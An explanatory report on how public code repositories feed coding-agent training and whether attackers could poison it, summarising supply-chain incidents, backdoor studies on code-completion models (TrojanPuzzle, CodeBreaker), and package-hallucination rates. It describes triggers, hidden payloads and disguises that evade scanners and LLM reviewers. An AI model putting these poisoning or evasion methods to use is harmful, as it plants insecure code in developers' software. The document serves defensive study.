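# Insecure coding habits and attacker-controlled packages learned from public code repositories

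## How public repositories become training material for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project, edits its files, runs commands and installs packages to finish a programming task. Developers train these agents partly on public repositories. A repository stores a project's source code, its tests and a record of every change. GitHub, the largest hosting site, holds many millions of repositories. The people who run a project, its maintainers, decide which changes to merge into it. Everyone else can publicly post an issue to report a problem or ask for a feature, or a pull request to propose a change to the code.

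This material suits training because it pairs real problems with solutions that working programmers accepted. But strangers can also contribute to it, which raises the question of whether training on it could teach an agent to weaken security checks or add an attacker-controlled dependency (an outside package that a program needs to run). The answer depends largely on which parts of a repository reach the model, in what form, and who could have written them.

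### Text, demonstrations and practice

A developer first trains a language model on long passages of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting each next fragment. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes how the developers used public code. They took fresh snapshots from the major code hosting sites and collected more web pages that contain code, which together enlarged their stock of unique code by 28 percent. In a later phase, they joined a repository's files, issues, pull requests and recorded changes into single training sequences, so that each problem appeared alongside its fix. That collection held about 10 million issue and pull request pairs, or about 160 billion tokens (word fragments).

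Developers also train models to imitate good work, either a fix that a person wrote or the recorded session of another agent. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project of Alibaba's Qwen team, had an existing model attempt tasks drawn from public repositories under five different agent programs. The team kept the 500,000 sessions whose final code passed the task's tests and a further quality filter, and trained a smaller model on them. The training covered the whole transcript, including the files and command output that the first agent had read, so repository text again became training data. Zhipu's developers were more selective. They left mistaken steps in the transcript but did not train the model to reproduce them, so that it could learn to recover from an error without learning to make it.

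In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the agent learns by practice. It attempts a task, and an automatic grader scores each complete attempt, called a rollout, usually by running tests. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In GLM-5's agent training, the updates counted only text the model generated, not output from the repository or the command line. A line in a repository can therefore shape the model at this stage only indirectly, by changing what the agent does or the score it gets.

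GLM-5 went through all of these training phases in sequence. A popular project can supply text for the early phases and tasks for the later ones, and the same merged fix may appear in both.

### From a merged fix to a training task

Suppose a user of a calendar library files an issue reporting that the library miscounts the days in leap years. A volunteer opens a pull request that corrects one function and adds a leap-year test, and the maintainers merge it.

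Chen and colleagues describe how such a change becomes a training task. They gathered 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and dropped those that touched too many files or lines and those without tests. They prioritized pull requests linked to an issue. About a million candidates remained. For each, a language model splits the change into a "fix patch" with the corrected function and a "test patch" with the new test.

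A building agent then works inside an isolated virtual machine. It adds the test to the old, faulty version of the project, installs the project's dependencies, and writes a short grading script. The script normally runs the tests from the pull request. If there is no simple way to run them, the agent may write a new test.

The script must then fail on the code from before the fix and pass once the fix patch is applied. If it does not, the agent is told of the failure and tries again, up to a fixed limit. These retries raised the share of successful builds from 82.6 to 94 percent on a held-out set of pull requests. In the same loop, a language model reads the script and rejects it if it only searches the source files for the expected wording instead of running the program. The result is a training environment made up of the issue as the assignment, a runnable copy of the faulty repository,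 and a grader.

*GLM-5* reports that Zhipu's developers further sort the tests into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. A fail-to-pass test fails before the fix and passes after it, which indicates that the reported problem is gone. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and is used to catch fixes that break something else.

During training, the agent receives the complaint about leap years and the faulty code, but not the volunteer's fix. It searches the files, edits them and runs commands, then the grader returns a pass or a fail. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 200 turns per attempt in their experiments. GLM-5's developers sampled several attempts at each task and compared each one's reward with the group's average, so that the update favoured attempts that scored above it.

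The finished environment combines the work of many people. Whoever filed the issue wrote the assignment, and the volunteer usually wrote the tests. The library's contributors wrote the surrounding code, and the dependencies come from other projects. But Chen and colleagues built 90,571 of their environments from pull requests with no linked issue, using the pull request's title and description as the assignment, so one contributor may have written the problem, the solution and the test.

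### How large the collections have become

The first open collections of coding tasks are recent and were small. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, count SWE-Gym among the earliest, with 2,438 tasks from real repositories. SWE-smith followed with about 50,000 tasks, and R2E-Gym with over 8,000. *SWE-MILE* (2026) notes that the method also changed, with SWE-smith's makers inserting artificial bugs into real code and R2E-Gym's generating tasks and tests automatically. Counts for these two collections vary with the version and how tasks are counted, and elsewhere *SWE-TRACE* gives 14,000 for SWE-smith and 4,600 for R2E-Gym.

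By February 2026 the largest collection, SWE-Universe, was more than three hundred times the size of SWE-Gym. It held 807,693 environments from 52,960 repositories, with Python the most common language and JavaScript and TypeScript together close behind. The same month, GLM-5's developers reported a smaller set of over 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, but they used it to train a flagship model. In March, *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced OpenSWE, a collection of Python environments released with the tools that built them.

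| Collection | Date | Environments or tasks | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2024 | 2,438 | Issues in real repositories |
| SWE-smith | 2025 | about 50,000 | Artificial bugs in 128 repositories |
| R2E-Gym | 2025 | over 8,000 | Generated tasks and tests in real code |
| SWE-Universe | February 2026 | 807,693 | Pull requests in 52,960 repositories |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | over 10,000 | Issues and pull requests in thousands of repositories |
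| OpenSWE | March 2026 | 45,320 | Pull requests in about 12,800 Python repositories |

A model learns from less than these totals suggest. Fu and colleagues spent about $891,000 on building their environments and another $576,000 on sampling agent sessions and selecting tasks of suitable difficulty. They kept about 13,000 recorded sessions from roughly 9,000 environments, a fifth of the collection. Chen and colleagues also removed tasks that were too easy or too hard before reinforcement learning.

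The size of these datasets also means that models do much of the checking. For SWE-Universe, a single Qwen model split the pull requests, wrote the graders and inspected those graders for shortcuts. A separate judging agent then rated the quality of each task, looking for vague assignments, faulty environments and tests that did not match the description. It was right 78.72 percent of the time on a benchmark labelled by people.

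### What builders check when they choose repositories

The published selection rules are short. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese retailer JD.com, requires more than ten GitHub stars and at least two merged pull requests to "guarantee the quality and maturity" of the source. A star is a bookmark that any account holder can add to a repository. Fu and colleagues set the minimum at five stars and call the star count "a proxy for community validation and project maturity". They also require a linked issue with a description and a change to more than the test files.

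Other builders select projects mainly for usability. Han and colleagues began with more than 1,000 repositories and kept the 77 that had runnable tests and that they could build in a container. For the 10 million pairs in its text collection, GLM-5's team instead relaxed its repository requirements to widen the pool but tightened the quality filter on individual issues.

Code used only as text goes through different filters. JD.com's engineers took code from The Stack v2, a public collection of source code, and extracted more from GitHub themselves. They removed duplicates and scored each file with a small model trained to approximate a larger model's judgement. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* lists signals including repetition, file length, whether the code can be parsed, and suspicious patterns such as encoded content. Checking for suspicious patterns might catch some hostile files, though the report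 presents it as a way to remove noise.

These rules exclude a good deal of code. A repository created last week, with no users and no history, fails the star minimum, and a change without a working test never becomes a task in most of these pipelines. But the rules measure popularity, activity and whether the code runs. The published descriptions mention no check on who wrote a change or whether it made the program less secure. Companies may run security checks that they leave out of their technical reports, so this omission is weak evidence about actual practice, and an outsider cannot tell from the reports how much protection there is.

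### Who can change public code

In April 2024, leaders of two open-source foundations wrote that projects welcome contributions "from anyone, anywhere", but that a maintainer's access calls for "a higher level of earned trust". ITPro covered their warning in *Fears over copycat XZ-style attacks mount*. A stranger can file an issue on most projects without asking, but normally needs a maintainer's approval to change the code. An attacker who wants to avoid that approval can try to become a maintainer or take over a maintainer's account.

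The warning followed the best-known example of the patient approach, which targeted XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Fortune (2024) recounted how someone using the name "Jia Tan" spent years getting involved in the project and eventually took over much of it. Andres Freund, a developer, discovered the scheme after noticing that remote logins on his own machines had become slow. On 29 March 2024 he reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that both the repository and the official release files contained hidden malicious code, which probably gave an attacker a way into affected servers. He thought it more likely that the committer was directly involved than that someone had broken into the committer's system. Few Linux distributions had yet adopted the affected versions.

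Stealing a maintainer's account is a faster way to distribute malicious code. In March 2026 attackers deceived the maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million downloads a week, and used the stolen account to publish new versions that pulled in a malicious dependency. In *Batten Down Your Packages*, an analysis from Google's threat intelligence group, Vanderlee and Carrera (2026) attribute the operation to a North Korean actor. The npm registry, the public service from which developers install JavaScript packages, removed the bad versions within three hours, but Vanderlee and Carrera report that their group still supported affected customers in 13 countries.

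In *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, the open-source maintainer Filippo Valsorda (2025) sorted 18 entries by root cause to find out how attackers usually get in. Phishing accounts for five. Another five began with automated GitHub workflows that ran with high privileges on content from outsiders, such as a pull request or a comment, so the attacker did not need anyone to merge anything. In two cases, including XZ, and possibly a third, the previous owners in effect handed over control.

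Requiring at least five or ten stars would exclude neither XZ nor axios. The attacks on both projects targeted the computers that run the software, and the accounts of them describe no effect on any model's training. They show that hostile changes can enter trusted projects, but only experiments on models can determine whether such changes would survive data collection and training and alter a model's behaviour. A crawler has little time to copy a bad release that is available for only three hours, but SWE-Universe drew on five years of pull requests, so a change that nobody caught in 2021 could become a training task in 2026.

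### Poisoning a model and misleading an agent

Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. A model can also pick up careless habits from public code, much of which is careless, but this is not poisoning if the programmers meant no harm. The payload is the output or action that the attacker wants from the model, such as code that leaves out a security check. A poisoned model might produce its payload in many situations, or only when a particular cue is present, such as a phrase in the request. Planted behaviour that depends on a cue is called a backdoor, and the cue is its trigger. Security engineers also use "backdoor" for a hidden way into a computer system, which is the sense in Freund's report on XZ. A backdoor in a model is harder to find than a general bad habit, because a tester who does not know the trigger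 sees ordinary behaviour.

An attacker can also interfere with the agent while it works instead of tampering with its training data, for example by putting misleading text in a file that the agent will read. An attack on Microsoft in June 2026 was of this kind, although it relied more on automatic execution than on misleading text. The Hacker News (2026), citing the security firm StepSecurity, reported that someone had used a contributor's account to push a malicious commit to one of the company's repositories. The commit added configuration files that ran code as soon as a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool or an ordinary editor. Microsoft disabled more than 70 of its repositories during the investigation, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*.

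That attack reached only people who opened an affected copy, and taking the repositories offline stopped new downloads from them. Successful poisoning would alter a model's weights, which that attack did not need to do. The behaviour could then appear in projects the attacker had never touched, and deleting the original repository would not remove it. Poisoning is harder, though, because the planted material has to pass selection and filtering and affect a model that also learns from trillions of other tokens, and the effect has to survive later training.

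## Poisoned code-completion models

The earliest evidence that public code can poison a model comes from code-completion models, which suggest the next few words or lines as a programmer types. These models were small enough for a university group to train one in less than a day on a single graphics card, so researchers could plant material in the training data and compare the model's suggestions before and after. Three studies published between 2020 and 2024 built on one another, and each new attack avoided a filter that would have stopped the previous one.

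### The first demonstration

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) studied two kinds of model that commercial tools then used. The first, Pythia, predicted the next method or field name from a program's structure, and Microsoft offered it in an extension for its Visual Studio editor. The second was based on GPT-2, a general language model with over 100 million parameters. The team trained both on 2,800 popular Python repositories from GitHub.

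They assumed an attacker who could add files to repositories that the developer would collect, but had no other access to the training and no access to the victim's computer. They did not expect popularity filters to keep such an attacker out, because at the time 600 stars put a project among the 5,000 most popular Python repositories, and several websites sold stars. They also tested a more powerful attacker who could retrain the finished model. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this model poisoning, to distinguish it from attacks that change only the data.

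The payloads were three insecure choices that programmers already make by mistake. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns in the original text because it turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext. The second was an obsolete version of the protocol that protects internet connections, and the third was a setting that makes password-based encryption too easy to crack. All three are valid code, so they look like ordinary suggestions. The trigger was the coding situation, such as any line where a programmer has to choose an encryption mode, so the attacker never had to modify the victim's code.

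Most attacks used between 800 and 2,400 poisoned files, but the paper does not say what share of the training data these made up. The team measured success by how often the insecure option became the model's first suggestion. In the GPT-2 model, ECB went from never coming first to coming first in every test file. The obsolete protocol rose from 2.2 to 90.5 percent of files, and the weak password setting from 0.6 to 77.4 percent. The attacks were less effective on Pythia, where the obsolete protocol came first in 39.5 percent of files and ECB never did.

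Poisoning barely changed the GPT-2 model's general accuracy. The right answer was among its top five suggestions about 93 percent of the time with or without the poison, so a routine quality test would not have detected the attack. The model also suggested insecure options before it was poisoned, and the poison moved them higher in the ranking. ECB was already among the top five suggestions in every test file, partly because the test allowed only options that the encryption library offers.

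Schuster and colleagues also tried to confine the behaviour to one project's files, identified by features such as a standard comment at the top. This worked poorly when the attacker controlled only the training data. The GPT-2 model ranked ECB first in 49.5 percent of the targeted files but also in 22 percent of the others. With direct access to the model, the figures were 73.6 and 0.3 percent. With Pythia and one payload, data alone gave a sharper split, 96.7 against 11.7 percent, so precision depended on the model and payload as well as the attacker's access.

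The team then tested three defences. Two of them look for training files that produce unusual activity inside the model. Both wrongly flagged between 18 and 90 percent of the clean files, even with the unrealistic advantage of having examples of the attacker's own files. The third, fine-pruning, removes the network's least active units and retrains the rest on code that the defender must know to be clean. It stopped the GPT-2 model from offering ECB as its first suggestion, but it lowered general accuracy by about 2 percentage points in that model and by up to 7 in Pythia.

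### Keeping the payload out of sight

Schuster and colleagues' poisoned files contained the insecure code in plain view. A developer could find many such files with a static analyser, which searches code for known weaknesses without running it, and discard them before training. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) looked for attacks that would evade this filtering. They kept the earlier method as a baseline, called Simple, and added two of their own.

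Covert places the insecure example in a source file's documentation text. Static analysers usually skip this text because it never runs, but a language model learns from it. A defender who searched whole files for the insecure code would still find it. TrojanPuzzle is meant to evade that search too, by never including the whole dangerous part of the suggestion in the training data. The poisoned files train the model to complete a suggestion with a piece taken from elsewhere in the same file. If a programmer's own code contains the missing piece, the model copies it and produces the full insecure line. The attack fails if the piece is absent. It was present in 98 percent of the relevant files for one weakness, but in only 37 percent for another.

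The assumed attacker controls some of the public files that a developer uses to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller collection. The attacker does not need to know the model's design. Aghakhani and colleagues used the 350-million and 2.7-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen, an open family of models from Salesforce. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned the smaller version on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2 percent) were poisoned.

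They repeated the experiment for four common weaknesses, which would let an outsider run scripts in other people's browsers, read files outside a permitted folder, take over a program through hostile input data, or alter a database query. For each weakness they took 40 real files that the model had not seen, cut them off just before the secure line, and had the model generate 50 suggestions for each. The table gives the share of these prompts for which at least one suggestion contained the payload, averaged over the four weaknesses and three passes through the data.

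| Attack | 350M model, ten suggestions | 350M model, fifty suggestions | 350M model, ten suggestions, twice the training files | 2.7B model, ten suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 41.88% | 56.88% | 36.25% | 35.42% |
| Covert | 41.25% | 54.58% | 34.79% | 34.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.42% | 38.54% | 20.00% | 18.54% |

Moving the payload into documentation barely reduced the attack's success rate. Leaving out part of the payload halved the success rate when the model gave ten suggestions per prompt. The original model already produced two of the four weaknesses, so some of these suggestions would have appeared without the poison. Averaged over all four weaknesses, though, the original model gave at least one insecure suggestion out of ten for only 3.75 percent of prompts, so most of the effect came from the poison.

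The script weakness was the hardest to plant, which Aghakhani and colleagues attribute to the rarity of its insecure code. That code occurred seven times in the 18,310 repositories they collected, compared with 504 times for the file-reading weakness, which the attacks planted far more successfully. If they are right, poisoning works best when it strengthens a bad habit that models already learn from public code. More passes through the poisoned data did not help the attacker, and success usually fell after the second pass.

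Coding ability was again a poor warning sign of poisoning. After the third pass, the small poisoned models solved 14.63 percent of HumanEval's 164 short programming problems within fifty tries, compared with 17.68 percent for a model fine-tuned on clean data. The poisoned versions of the larger model scored higher than its clean version.

Fine-pruning did less well here than in the earlier study. Aghakhani and colleagues tested it only on the file-reading weakness. They removed 4 percent of the units in part of the network and retrained the model for ten passes over clean files. The share of prompts with at least one insecure suggestion among ten fell from 80 to 55 percent for Simple and from 55 to 25 percent for TrojanPuzzle. They then put ten poisoned files into the set of 10,000 supposedly clean ones. After three passes of retraining on this set, neither attack had weakened.

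### What "one in ten" means

A rate of 41.88 percent at ten suggestions means that for about 42 out of 100 prompts, at least one of the ten suggestions was insecure. The share of individual suggestions that are insecure can be much lower. If every suggestion had the same independent chance *p* of being insecure, the chance of at least one insecure suggestion among *k* would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With ten suggestions, a *p* of 5.3 percent would give 41.88 percent.

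The same *p* would give 93 percent at fifty suggestions, but Aghakhani and colleagues measured 56.88 percent, so the suggestions are not independent draws with one common probability. Some prompts produce the payload repeatedly, while others almost never do. The average chance that a single suggestion is insecure could range from about 4 percent, if each affected prompt produced one insecure suggestion in ten, to about 42 percent, if all ten were insecure. The published figures also slightly favour the attacker, because the team tried three randomness settings and reported the highest result.

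The later paper *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the three attacks for the script weakness, with a trigger phrase in the prompt, and reported how many prompts were affected and how many suggestions were insecure. After one pass through the data, the model poisoned with Simple made at least one insecure suggestion for 22 of 40 prompts (55 percent), and 154 of its 400 suggestions were insecure (38.5 percent). TrojanPuzzle affected 8 of 40 prompts (20 percent), but only 14 of 400 suggestions were insecure (3.5 percent).

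The right measure depends on how people use the tool. A programmer who browses a list of suggestions, or asks again until one fits, may see the one bad suggestion in ten. For a tool that inserts its first suggestion, the rate for single suggestions is the better measure, although even a low rate adds up over thousands of requests.

### Payloads that scanners miss

Covert and TrojanPuzzle hide the payload in the training data, but the poisoned model still writes ordinary insecure code, which a scanner on the programmer's computer can catch. Yan and colleagues designed the CodeBreaker attack to work against a developer who scans both the training files and the model's output. The attacker again controls some public repositories and does not know which scanners the developer uses. CodeBreaker disguises the payloads so that the code remains insecure but scanners no longer recognize the weakness.

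The set-up followed TrojanPuzzle, using the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model and 80,000 files, 160 of them supplied by the attacker. Of those 160, 140 carried the payload and 20 were unaltered examples. The model generated ten suggestions for each of 40 prompts. When the prompts contained a trigger phrase, the model poisoned with the version of the attack built to evade static analysers gave at least one working insecure suggestion for 25 prompts after the first training pass and 18 after the third. In total, 178 of the 400 suggestions were working and insecure after the first pass, and 123 after the third. Without the phrase, the model produced the payload for at most one prompt.

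The payload mostly appeared only with the trigger when the trigger was a phrase. When Yan and colleagues used an ordinary line of code instead, the payload also appeared without the trigger for 9 to 16 of the 40 prompts after the first pass. They suggest that such a line resembles normal programming too closely for the model to treat it as a special cue. A backdoor that activates without its trigger is easier for a defender to find.

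Yan and colleagues tested the disguises on 15 weaknesses against five static analysers. The three analysers used to develop the disguises missed every example their rules covered. Of the two reserved for testing, SonarCloud missed 94 to 100 percent of the examples, depending on the weakness, and CodeQL missed 62 to 100 percent. A heavier disguise, designed to evade GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, escaped detection in all ten trials for nine of the 15 weaknesses. GPT-4 detected the hardest weakness to hide in six of ten trials.

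The disguises also worked against models they were not designed for. Of 30 weaknesses altered to get past GPT-4, Meta's Llama-3 detected one and Google's Gemini Advanced detected five. GPT-4 also raised false alarms on harmless code with similar features, for 20 of 20 snippets in one test and 13 of 20 in another, so a stricter reviewer would have had drawbacks too. All of these reviewers date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are much stronger, so the miss rates are a poor guide to what a scanner would overlook today.

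### Whether programmers notice

A poisoned suggestion does harm only if a programmer accepts it. Yan and colleagues asked ten programmers, six of them with security experience, to complete one task with the poisoned model and another with a clean one. All ten ended up with at least one of the planted weaknesses in their code, including one who edited the suggestions slightly. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the two models, but a study of ten people would detect only a very large difference.

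*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger study, which began with a survey of 238 people, mostly computer science students with some paid programming experience. About half said they often or always trusted code from completion tools, but only 12 percent said so of tools that generate whole snippets from a written request. Of those who answered a follow-up email, 92 percent did not know what a poisoning attack was.

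They then split 30 professional developers from three companies into three equal groups. One group had a code-completion tool, one had a tool that generated snippets, and one had no assistant, though everyone could search the web. The developers had to encrypt personal data, query a database and look up an internet address. Both tools ran on a 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen model that the researchers had poisoned with the TrojanPuzzle method. They chose triggers that would come up naturally in these tasks and did not tell the participants about the poisoning.

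In the table, the first figure is the share of developers whose finished code had the weakness. The figure in brackets is the share who took it from the poisoned suggestion.

| Weakness | Completion tool | Snippet generator | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) | 11% |
| Unsafe database query | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) | 90% |
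| Unsafe system command | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) | 20% |

The developers with the snippet generator accepted far more of the planted code, although people in the survey had said they trusted such tools less. Oh and colleagues attribute this to how people worked. Those with the completion tool usually began with a web search and copied an example, so the tool had little chance to make suggestions. Those with the generator asked it for a first draft, skimmed the result and checked that it ran. The security specialists, 12 of the 30 participants, did no better overall. Several knew about the risks but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available.

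The poison could hardly have made the results of the database task worse, because nine of the ten developers without an assistant wrote an unsafe query on their own. The study also had no group with an unpoisoned assistant. An ordinary model might have suggested some of the same insecure code, so the comparison with no assistant cannot separate the effect of the poison from the effect of using an assistant. The tasks were artificial, and the participants had no stake in the finished program. The bracketed figures are firmer evidence, because each weakness included in them came from a suggestion that the developer accepted.

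### A share of the data or a number of documents

The early experiments used small training sets, in which 0.2 percent is not many files. Aghakhani and colleagues had already found a hint that larger sets don't require proportionally more poisoned files. When they doubled the training set to 160,000 files but kept the same 160 poisoned ones, halving the share to 0.1 percent, the Simple attack's success rate at ten suggestions fell only from 41.88 to 36.25 percent, and TrojanPuzzle's hardly changed. For the file-reading weakness, they tripled the set and again saw no significant difference.

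In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the question on a much larger scale. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received more text, following a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and repeated each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

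The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker might control 0.1 percent, which in the largest training set would have been about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

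Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Tests on GPT-3.5-Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave similar results.

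The figure of 250 documents comes from tests of one easy behaviour and may not apply to insecure code. The paper leaves open whether more complex behaviours, such as backdoors in agents, need more documents. The contrast between rare and common payloads in TrojanPuzzle suggests that the number varies with what the attacker wants. Leading models also train on trillions of tokens, well beyond the range tested. Still, the result means that a developer cannot assume a few hundred hostile files are harmless because they are mixed in with millions of others. A filter that removes 99 percent of bad files from a large collection may still leave enough to poison a model.

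### From completion models to agents

These experiments show that files from strangers can change a specific security decision that a model makes while its general performance stays about the same. This matters for coding agents because their developers train them on the same kind of text. Covert's success means that comments and documentation in repository files deserve the same scrutiny as the code.

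The success rates do not transfer as easily. In all three completion studies, the researchers put the poisoned files directly into the training set, so they did not test whether a hostile repository would be collected or would pass the quality filters that developers now use. In the CodeGen experiments, the poisoned fine-tuning was the last training the model received before the test. An agent is usually trained on repository text much earlier, so the poison would have to survive the later stages of training. None of these studies placed poison in a training environment.

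Present agents are also far larger than the models in these studies, and the evidence on how size affects poisoning is mixed. Aghakhani and colleagues had slightly less success with their larger model, whereas Souly and colleagues found that larger models were no more resistant, up to 13 billion parameters. Present agents are better at recognizing insecure code too, which might help them reject a bad habit or might make no difference to what they write by default.

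The test prompts stopped where a security decision was due, and the researchers counted what the completion model wrote next. An agent also writes the surrounding code, runs it, reads the errors and revises, so it can correct an insecure line after writing it, which a completion model can't. But errors prompt a correction only if something fails, and a program that encrypts data in ECB mode will still encrypt and decrypt it correctly. The agent's users resemble the developers who had the snippet generator in Oh and colleagues' study, who received finished code, checked that it worked and mostly kept it.

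All the payloads in this research were insecure lines of code. Aghakhani and colleagues mention, but did not test, the possibility that a cloud company could poison a model to recommend the company's own libraries over a competitor's. The programmer still has to install a library that a completion tool suggests, whereas a coding agent can install it without asking.

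## Package names that models invent and attackers can register

When a coding agent needs a library, it gives the library's name to a package manager, the program that downloads and installs packages. The package manager looks the name up in a package registry, usually PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and installs whatever it finds under that exact name. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails with a "not found" error.

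Language models sometimes write the names of packages that do not exist, a mistake that researchers call package hallucination. If nobody has registered the name, the mistake only makes the installation fail. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a new user's first upload, as Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). Once an attacker holds the name, the same mistake installs the attacker's code, and the error message that would have revealed the mistake no longer appears.

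Registering a package under a name that models invent is called slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word in April 2025, from "AI slop" and "typosquatting". In typosquatting, which is older, the attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a popular package and waits for someone to mistype it. In dependency confusion, the attacker works out what a company calls one of its private packages and publishes a package with that name on a public registry. Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* explains that npm may then install the public package if its version number is higher. Slopsquatting requires no typing error or knowledge of the victim, only a model that invents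 the same name for many people.

### The 2024 baseline

Most later work starts from *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), which Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. According to Churilov's summary, an average of 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent. The models invented 205,474 distinct names, and 81 percent of those names were each invented by only one model.

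An invented package name is of little use to an attacker unless models keep producing it. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026), a security vendor's summary, reports that when researchers ran the same prompts ten times each, 43 percent of the invented names came back every time. Many of the others were one-off errors.

Few of the names had ever belonged to a Python package. Socket, a company that screens packages for malware, reports that only 0.17 percent matched packages that PyPI had removed between 2020 and 2022. Another 8.7 percent of the invented Python names were real npm packages, so the models may have confused Python with JavaScript. *PackMonitor* (2026), which presents a tool that blocks bad names as a model writes, also counts a package from the wrong language as a hallucination. Such a name can still be available on the registry that the program would use.

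### The same prompts on 2026 models

In April 2026, Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same 39,969 prompts to five newer models. About half of the prompts are questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. Each model answered each prompt once, giving 199,840 answers after five were lost.

Version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all its earlier figures. Churilov had compared the names with package lists from 2025, but for this version looked up each name on the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov counted a name as absent only if none of the four checks found it. For names that existed, the package's creation date showed whether the package already existed when the model wrote the name.

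| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 31.51% |

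The first column gives the percentage of package mentions, counting repeats, that were invented. The second gives the percentage of all answers, including those that mention no package, that contain at least one invented name. Of the roughly 30,000 package mentions by Claude Haiku 4.5, 1,098 (3.63 percent) were invented. They appeared in about 935 of its 39,969 answers (2.34 percent). Spracklen and colleagues counted mentions, so only the first percentage can be compared with theirs. The second is closer to the chance that a single request produces an invented name.

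GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented names as a share of package mentions but the lowest as a share of answers. It declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and because refusals contain no package names, they lower only the second rate. When it did answer, about 3.1 percent of its answers contained an invented name.

### Why the corrected rates are lower

Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of 4.62 to 6.10 percent of mentions. The new checks lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, mainly because Churilov had counted some correct code as wrong. A Python package can have one name for installation and another for use in code. Programmers install the image library Pillow, for example, but import it as PIL. A checker that looks up every imported name on PyPI will wrongly report some of these import names as invented.

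Churilov now accepts an imported name if a published list links it to a real package. This removed between 144 and 207 mentions per model. A name still counted as invented if a model had also used it in an installation command, because that command would fetch whatever someone had registered under that name. Smaller corrections removed packages that already existed when the model named them and names that no registry would accept.

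The list covers only about 1,157 import names, so some rarer mismatches still count as inventions. But the software that extracted the names probably missed other inventions, because it recognized only the most common installation commands and, for Python, only the first package in each command.

The corrected figures for all five models fall between those of the best model of 2024 and that year's commercial average. The comparison is approximate, because Churilov applied the new checks only to the 2026 answers. If the 2024 figures contain similar errors, the older models were better than they appear. The prompts may also have been in the models' training data, since Spracklen and colleagues published them in January 2025. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only open model in the test, so its good result is weak evidence of how well smaller open models that programmers run on their own computers would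 do.

The models also invented a larger share of the packages they named when a language model had written the prompts (4.8 to 5.4 percent) than when the prompts were Stack Overflow questions (2.3 to 3.1 percent). All five invented packages at a higher rate in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov suggests that Python's less consistent naming leaves more ways to form a plausible wrong name, but did not test this.

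### Names that all five models invented

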